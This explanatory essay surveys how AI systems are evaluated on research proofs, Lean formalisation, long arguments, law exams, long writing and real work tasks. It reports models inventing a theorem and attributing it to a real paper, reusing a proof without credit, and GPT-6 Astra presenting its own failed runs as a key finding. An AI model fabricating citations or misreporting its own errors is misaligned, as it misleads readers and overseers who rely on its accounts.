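For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) chose ten problems from fields such as geometry, probability and algebra. Each had a human proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. The contributors first tried their problems on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the final ten. The set is therefore probably harder for AI than a random sample of research problems with proofs of that length.

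The organizers ran four systems themselves, giving each up to 24 hours and no human help. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received one prompt per problem. The other three, ProofCouncil, Moonshot and Momus, were harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times to plan, check and revise its work.

Thirty specialists refereed the solutions, and only the editors could see which system had written each one. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject. Referees called an error minor if they would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the fix. The top two ratings counted as a pass.

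Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and between them the systems solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil passed on six, Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on five each, and Momus on one. ProofCouncil might have passed on a seventh, but a technical failure stopped it from submitting a solution to a problem that its main underlying model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved. Technical faults also disrupted Momus. ProofCouncil's run cost $3,186, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

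On some problems, checking only the final answer would have missed that the proof failed. In Problem 8, the systems had to determine whether a certain symmetry of a matroid (a structure that generalizes linear independence) extends to a larger object. It does, but Momus tried to prove that it doesn't. The other three systems argued for the right answer, but the referees passed none of their proofs. Graded with an answer key, those three would have earned three points in total instead of zero.

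Problem 5 was to determine whether a random process has at most one long-run equilibrium, and again the answer is yes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave a supposedly complete proof that cited a result as true everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", and that difference was the main difficulty of the problem. The organizers note that a non-expert would struggle to find this error. ProofCouncil reached the same conclusion with a sound and original argument that proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution did.

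On Problem 7, the answer and the argument are nearly the same. The four systems had to decide whether a certain kind of shape can always shrink to a point. All four answered no, gave a counterexample, and passed. A counterexample is easier to check than a long chain of reasoning.

An answer key would fail for a different reason on Problem 9, which asks for a description of certain numbers in terms of things one can count. Many descriptions are possible, and ProofCouncil, Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave three different correct answers, none of which matched the human one. Four other problems ask for a proof of a given statement, so they have no final answer to score.

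The referees repeatedly found that solutions covered routine steps in great detail and then rushed the hardest one. On Problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro explained the easy material clearly but gave the crucial step one vague paragraph, citing important works that didn't support it. On Problem 4, it quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. A grader who sampled a few steps at random would probably have found most of them correct.

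A pass did not mean the work was fit to publish. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them never cited his paper, even though they reused its labels B, T, D and H. The referees said a journal would probably reject a human author's paper for this, but they had agreed to put correctness first.

### The October 2026 round

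First Proof (2026) published the results of a third batch on October 14. This time the human proofs were at most 12 pages long, and referees scored correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Wrong solutions could lose points, so a system that was stuck was better off submitting nothing.

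Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without a harness, solved seven. Siege, an Anthropic system built on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted only five solutions, three of them correct. Humanize, the only system built on a model that anyone can download, solved none.

Adding a harness to a model didn't always improve its results. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as a base model for both ProofCouncil and another harness, MerLean. MerLean solved four problems, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven.

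First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each produced two more correct solutions than in June, while their costs fell to $1,888 and $36 respectively. Each round had ten new problems, so a rise of two could be luck, but the longer proofs and lower costs make real progress more likely. Writing lagged behind correctness, as only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately and a third of ProofCouncil's responses received negative average scores for exposition.

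### Proof checkers

Both rounds needed about thirty specialists and a two-day meeting to grade a few dozen proofs. A proof checker such as Lean can check correctness without the specialists. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof. A small core program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or results it has already checked.

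To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means twice some whole number, a proof must supply a whole number whose double is the sum. If the two numbers are 2m and 2n, that number is m + n, and Lean confirms that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean rejects m × n, and it rejects an appeal to a "standard argument" unless that argument is available as a checked result. The gaps that First Proof's referees found at the hardest steps would therefore stop a Lean proof from passing. Lean also checks the thousandth step of a long argument as strictly as the first.

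In early December 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Checking it took less than 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news page. Human referees might have needed months or years to reach the same confidence in a long written proof of such an important result.

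People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a careless definition counted every odd number as prime, the formal version would have a one-line proof, because any even number n is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and n − 1. Lean would accept that proof, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

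This matters more when proofs are produced in bulk. In October 2026 OpenAI released work on 372 open problems, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statements still had to be compared with the original problems. Comparing them is far less work than checking the proofs, but it still takes someone who understands the problem.

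Until recently, few models could write Lean proofs of hard theorems. Dekoninck and colleagues report that in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a set of university competition problems in ordinary language, while the best specialized Lean model proved less than 19%. In May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 74% on research questions with a final answer but only 17% on 41 research-level statements to prove in Lean. Part of that difference arises because the groundwork for a single statement can require thousands of lines of code. Models have since become much better at translating written proofs into checkable ones, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November.

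A formal proof can also be correct and add nothing new. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that checkers verify correctness but not novelty, and uses First Proof's second batch as an example. A Lean version of the borrowed proof for Problem 2 would pass whether or not it cited Schwartz. Passing also doesn't make a proof readable, so the referees' complaints about exposition would remain.

### Why law and philosophy have no Lean

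A proof checker works because mathematicians largely agree on the axioms and on which steps are valid. In the MMLU question about the salesman injured by an explosive charge in a driveway, a lawyer might argue that owners may not use deadly force just to protect property, that the charge was deadly force, and that the salesman can therefore recover damages. A program could confirm at once that the conclusion follows.

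But hardly anyone would dispute that step. The lawyer's work is to show that courts in that state accept the rule, that it covers this charge, and that the warning sign doesn't change the result. Earlier cases may support different outcomes, and a judge has to decide which is most similar. New facts can also defeat a good legal argument without exposing any error in it, for example if it turns out that the salesman had known about the charge. In mathematics, by contrast, adding an axiom never invalidates an existing proof.

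Philosophers face a similar difficulty. If causing needless suffering is wrong and factory farming causes needless suffering, it follows that factory farming is wrong. The dispute is over what counts as needless, and writing the argument in a formal language would only turn it into a dispute over how to define a symbol.

Programs can still check parts of such arguments, for example whether the cases in a legal memo exist and whether the quotations match. These checks would catch faults like the invented theorem on Problem 4, but a lawyer has to judge whether the cases support the client.

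## Does success on short answers carry over to long texts?

A GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps to solve, while a legal opinion may take hundreds. One bad step can ruin the opinion's conclusion. A model that does well on short problems could therefore fail on most long ones, even if the individual steps are no harder.

### The arithmetic of length

If a model gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ, as with SciBench's many-step problems. The table applies this formula to a school-size problem and to a long argument. The last column gives the number of steps at which the chance of getting them all right falls to one half.

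| Accuracy per step | 8 steps | 200 steps | Length with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 96% | 37% | 138 steps |
| 99.8% | 98% | 67% | 346 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 82% | 693 steps |

If errors are independent and any error makes the result wrong, models with per-step accuracies of 99% and 99.8% score almost the same on eight-step problems, at 92% and 98%. On a 200-step argument, their success rates would be about 13% and 67%.

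The last column comes from a formula that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive for any success rate s:

length = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, this length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% adds four points to the score on eight-step problems, and halving the error rate again adds only two, but each halving doubles the length of argument the model can manage. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. They cite the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of software tasks that models complete half the time was doubling every seven months. METR is still finding fast progress, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities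 they test are getting harder to measure.

Short tests are especially poor at distinguishing between highly accurate models. Raising per-step accuracy from 99.8% to 99.9% increases the chance of completing a 200-step argument without error by 15 percentage points, but the increase is less than one point for an eight-step argument. Errors in the answer key can easily hide a difference that small.

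However, the formula also supports using exam scores to rank models, because the model with the higher p also has the higher pⁿ for every n. If errors only accumulated, a precise enough short test would rank models correctly for texts of any length. A score of 98% would greatly overstate a model's accuracy on long arguments, but the better model would still rank first. The ranking can change only if models differ in something that short problems don't reveal, such as whether they notice their own mistakes.

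The formula does not account for repair, because it treats any error as fatal. Suppose a model with 99% accuracy per step catches and repairs four out of five of its errors. Only 0.2% of its steps stay wrong, and its success rate on 200 steps rises from 13% to 67%. Without repairs, even a model with 99.99% accuracy per step would complete a formal proof of 100,000 steps only about once in 22,000 attempts. Models can write very long proofs in Lean because the checker rejects bad steps and the model tries again.

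The other assumption is that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. A model might instead make no errors on nine topics out of ten but get only 90% of steps right on the tenth. Its average accuracy would also be 99%. It would score 94% on eight-step problems, close to the 92% in the table, but 90% on 200-step arguments, because all its failures would be on the tenth topic. Two models with similar scores on short problems can therefore score very differently on long arguments, and the short scores don't show which model will do better.

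### Long chains of very easy steps

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a simple task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total. If "chair" is 12 and "river" is −40, the total is 12 after the first turn and −28 after the second. The task requires no prior knowledge or planning, so a failure must come from carrying out the steps.

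Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters took this test without being allowed to reason before answering. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that were just as good at a single step, so a one-step test would not have shown the difference.

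Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. This might be because models do worse on long inputs, or because earlier mistakes in the input lead to more mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to control how many answers in it were wrong. With a fully correct record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The same models did worse when the record contained errors, and their accuracy fell further as the number of errors rose. They call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the way it has begun, so errors in the record make further errors more likely.

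Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Qwen3's reasoning versions were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every one was correct. This may be partly because they ignore their earlier answers, which they never mentioned in the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected. Ignoring earlier answers works for sums, which a model can add up again from the start, but it's less clear that it would help with an essay, where the tenth paragraph has to agree with the second.

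In a last experiment, models received many words at once and had to return the total in a single reply. The longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could not add up more than six words at that accuracy.

If the steps were independent, these lengths would imply an accuracy per step of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini. On an eight-step problem, the models would score 99.9% and 98.5%, so a gap of little more than one point on a short test would correspond to an 18-fold difference in length.

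All of these models are old, and their successors can presumably handle much longer lists. The task is also a poor stand-in for writing an argument. An early mistake in a running total makes every later total wrong, while an essay can still work despite a weak paragraph. An essay writer must also decide what the steps should be, a decision the experiment deliberately removed. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. Their result is good evidence that some models' accuracy does not stay constant over a long task, and that training can change how well a model handles length separately from how well it does a single step.

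### Answering the same question briefly and at length

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Can Multiple-choice Questions Really Be Useful in Detecting the Abilities of LLMs?* They gave nine models the same questions in multiple-choice and long-form versions, using four datasets in Chinese and English. The correlation between a model's answers to the two versions was relatively low. The models also favored options in certain positions, especially the first, a bias that can't affect answers written without options.

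Li and colleagues also compared the two formats on calibration. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. Multiple choice was the less reliable format by this measure. They also found that a more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate, since it may repeat the same mistake.

The study compares individual answers, so it doesn't show that the two forms would rank models differently. The same limitation applies to the low agreement between formats that Chandak and colleagues found on MATH. The study's models are also from 2024 or earlier.

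GPT-4's results from 2023 are older still, but they come from exams written for people. According to OpenAI's report, GPT-4 scored 169 out of 170 on the multiple-choice verbal section of the Graduate Record Examination, in the 99th percentile, but 4 out of 6 on the essay section, around the 54th percentile. It also scored only 2 out of 5 on both Advanced Placement English exams, which combine multiple choice with essays.

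GPT-4 got the top grade of 5 in Advanced Placement US History, which also requires essays. A history essay rewards remembering many relevant facts, and an essay on an unfamiliar poem doesn't. GPT-4's weak English results may therefore have more to do with literary analysis than with length or the move from multiple choice to essays. The essays in these exams are also short, since candidates write each one in under an hour.

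### Law exams in both formats

Law is the best source of later evidence, because law schools set both open and multiple-choice questions and legal work requires argument. *LEXam* (2025), by Fan, Ni and colleagues, contains 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions, in German and English, from 340 exams in 116 courses at the University of Zurich.

An open question describes a situation, and the student must spot the legal issue, recall the rule and apply it without a list of possible grounds like the one in MMLU's question about the salesman. In LEXam, three language models compare each open answer with a professor's model answer, and the lowest of their three scores counts. Their instructions are to penalize invented or incorrect citations of statutes and to reward answers that follow the structure of the professor's, so a good argument along different lines could lose marks.

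The multiple-choice questions are unusual too, because each presents several legal statements and offers combinations such as "only the first and third are correct" as options. Five statements that can each be right or wrong allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations. When Fan and colleagues offered all 32 as options, a model had to judge every statement because it could no longer rule out answers just because they weren't listed.

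Seven models took both the open questions and a set of 385 multiple-choice questions with varying numbers of options:

| Model | Open questions (out of 100) | 4 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 68.6% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.9 | 60.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 58.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.9 | 53.7% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9 | 57.5% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.5 | 58.6% | 16.0% |
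| o3-mini | 48.1 | 50.0% | 17.0% |

Across these models, the open scores correlate at about 0.88 with the four-option scores and 0.95 with the 32-option scores. The same two models lead in all three columns. These results support the defenders' case, particularly because the two formats used different questions and over 90% of the multiple-choice questions concerned Swiss law, compared with 63% of the open ones.

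DeepSeek-V3 is the main exception. It came third with four options, but second to last on the open questions and last with 32 options. This fits the idea that a short list of options helps some models more than others, but the four-option scores have standard errors of about 2.5 points, so chance could also have moved it up a few places. With seven models, the difference between 0.88 and 0.95 may also be chance.

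The areas of law that were hard for models differed between formats. In public law, models did relatively well on the open questions but relatively badly on the questions with 16 options. This could be because the questions themselves were different. Another difference clearly comes from the format. All models did worse, and reasoning models lost the most, when a multiple-choice question asked which statements were *incorrect*, a wording that clients rarely use when they ask for advice.

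Newer models have taken only parts of the test. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lead on the 16-option questions with 52.5% and 52.4%. On the open questions, GPT-5 leads with 70.2, but a preview of Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.4, 12 points below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. That drop probably reflects how the newer model writes or how the three judges read its answers, rather than weaker knowledge of the law. If writing style or judging can affect scores that much, there is reason to be wary of the test as a measure of legal skill.

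The main limit of this evidence is that the answers are short. The professors' reference answers average about 250 words, roughly a double-spaced page. LEXam shows that multiple-choice scores are a fair guide to how well models write a page of legal analysis, but not whether the same holds for a lawyer's brief, which can be fifty times as long and whose sections have to support one another.

LEXam is still one of the more demanding legal tests. Fan and colleagues compare it with nine earlier sets of legal questions. Two are true-or-false, six are multiple choice, and only one asks for written answers, which average 140 words. There is even less evidence for philosophy, history and political argument, so claims that exam scores do or don't predict a good 30-page argument in these subjects are mostly extrapolation.

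### Tests of long writing

A long text can fail in ways that a page can't. It can drift away from its plan, contradict itself or repeat itself. Contradiction gets harder to avoid faster than the text gets longer, because every new statement has to agree with all the earlier ones. A text with n statements contains

n × (n − 1) / 2

pairs that could conflict. That is 190 pairs for a short answer with 20 statements and 79,800 for a report with 400. Most pairs have nothing to do with each other, but the number that do will usually grow faster than the text.

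Two unrelated tests from 2024 are called LongGenBench. The one by Wu, Hee and colleagues measures whether models keep to a plan. A model might have to write a diary entry for every week of a year, with a birthday in one week and a recurring event every few weeks. The testers then check whether the required events appear in the right places. All ten models had trouble, and they did worse as the required length grew. The checking doesn't require an expert, but it doesn't measure how well the text is written, so a dull diary could get full marks if every event were in place.

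The other LongGenBench, by Liu, Dong and colleagues, has a model answer a series of questions from existing sets, including MMLU and GSM8K, in one long response. The questions and answer key stay the same, so little changes except the length. Scores fell by between 1.2% and 47.1%, depending on the model. Length alone can therefore lower performance even on exam questions. It also affects some models far more than others, so a short test could rank models wrongly for long work. But the benchmark doesn't test long arguments, where later steps depend on earlier ones, because its answers don't depend on one another.

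*HelloBench*, by Que, Duan and colleagues, also from 2024, tests the length and quality of the texts models write. Most of the models it tested couldn't produce more than about 4,000 words, and many of the longer texts were repetitive or declined in quality. MMLU can't reveal this because its answers are single letters. *WritingBench*, by Wu, Mei and colleagues, from 2025, covers a wider range of requests, from academic and legal writing to fiction and advertising. A model writes criteria for each request, and a model judge scores the result against them. This comes closer to measuring what readers care about than counting diary entries does, but the scores are subject to the leniency and bias of model judges.

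The models in these tests are now several generations old, and the 4,000-word ceiling in particular can't be used to judge what a current model can do. Newer models should not change how the tests have to be scored. Programs can check a plan or count repetitions at any length, but judging whether the end of a text follows from its beginning still takes a reader who has understood all of it.

### Epoch AI's own work

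Much more recent results come from tests of whole jobs. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The score is the share of rubric items a model's work meets, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

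Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in that round. Their scores were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software, but the index predicted the tie in their averages.

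Similar index scores did not predict similar results on Epoch's work tasks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, give Claude Fable 5.2 a record index score of 174, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

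OpenAI's model gained several points on the index between the two rounds but apparently none on the work tasks, if Epoch kept the tasks and grading the same. But about 11 tasks is a very small sample. If the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average gap is 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would be more than twice that, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

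Another test of professional work ranks the two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology, though they call it bad at software engineering. Both results can be right because Epoch's tasks are those of a small research group, while GDPx covers fields its makers consider most valuable for the strongest models. Part of the 17-point gap therefore comes from Epoch's choice of tasks, so the gap should not be read as the amount by which exam-style tests overrate GPT-6.2 Astra.

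Hong and colleagues say that, besides writing a long answer, models have to gather context and use tools, and that they did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that calls for judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. That conclusion would have been wrong even if every later step had been correct. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while a human designer made a simple one.

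Models can fail to ask why a result looks odd or to see what matters to a reader, and neither failure has much to do with the number of steps in a task. In the November round, Hong found that models doing research tasks tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. That is probably the most relevant result for a journal editor who wants a discussion section.

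### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced a larger test of finished work, based on freelance projects that clients had paid for. Human evaluators compare a model's product with the one a professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's November 2026 launch table for Claude Fable 5.2 listed that model at 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21% each.

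This is a large change in 13 months, and the older exam-style tests were already too close to their maximum scores to show it. But an all-or-nothing score makes steady progress look sudden, as long arguments do, because every part has to succeed. Suppose a client has ten independent requirements and rejects the work if any of them is missing. A model that meets each requirement 69% of the time would complete 2.5% of such projects, and one that meets each 91.5% of the time would complete 41%. The share of accepted projects would rise more than 16-fold, while the success rate on each requirement would rise by only a third.

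The same arithmetic explains how a model can meet 65% of Epoch's rubric items without finishing a single task to standard. If a task had ten independent items, the model would meet all of them about once in 74 attempts. Comparing an exam score with an automation rate therefore mixes up the kind of work and the strictness of the pass mark. GPT-6 Astra's 96% on GPQA Diamond and 21% on freelance projects don't show that it loses three-quarters of its ability when it has no answer options to choose from.

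The projects also differ from exam questions because they include architecture, 3D design, video, animation and audio, so a model has to operate software, work with the client's files and judge how something looks or sounds. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of the early failures fell below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. An agent can fail a project even if it writes well, for example by writing an excellent script for an explainer video and then exporting a file that won't open.

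Some of the improvement came from the stronger scaffolding (also called a harness) that the Center for AI Safety paired with the newer models. Better scaffolding can raise the automation rate without changing what the model would write in reply to a single question. Someone choosing an agent for freelance design should care about how well the model and scaffolding work together, and can rely on the 41.3% almost as it stands. The figure is much less useful for judging whether Fable 5.2 can sustain a long written argument, since most of the listed kinds of project involve pictures, sound or code.
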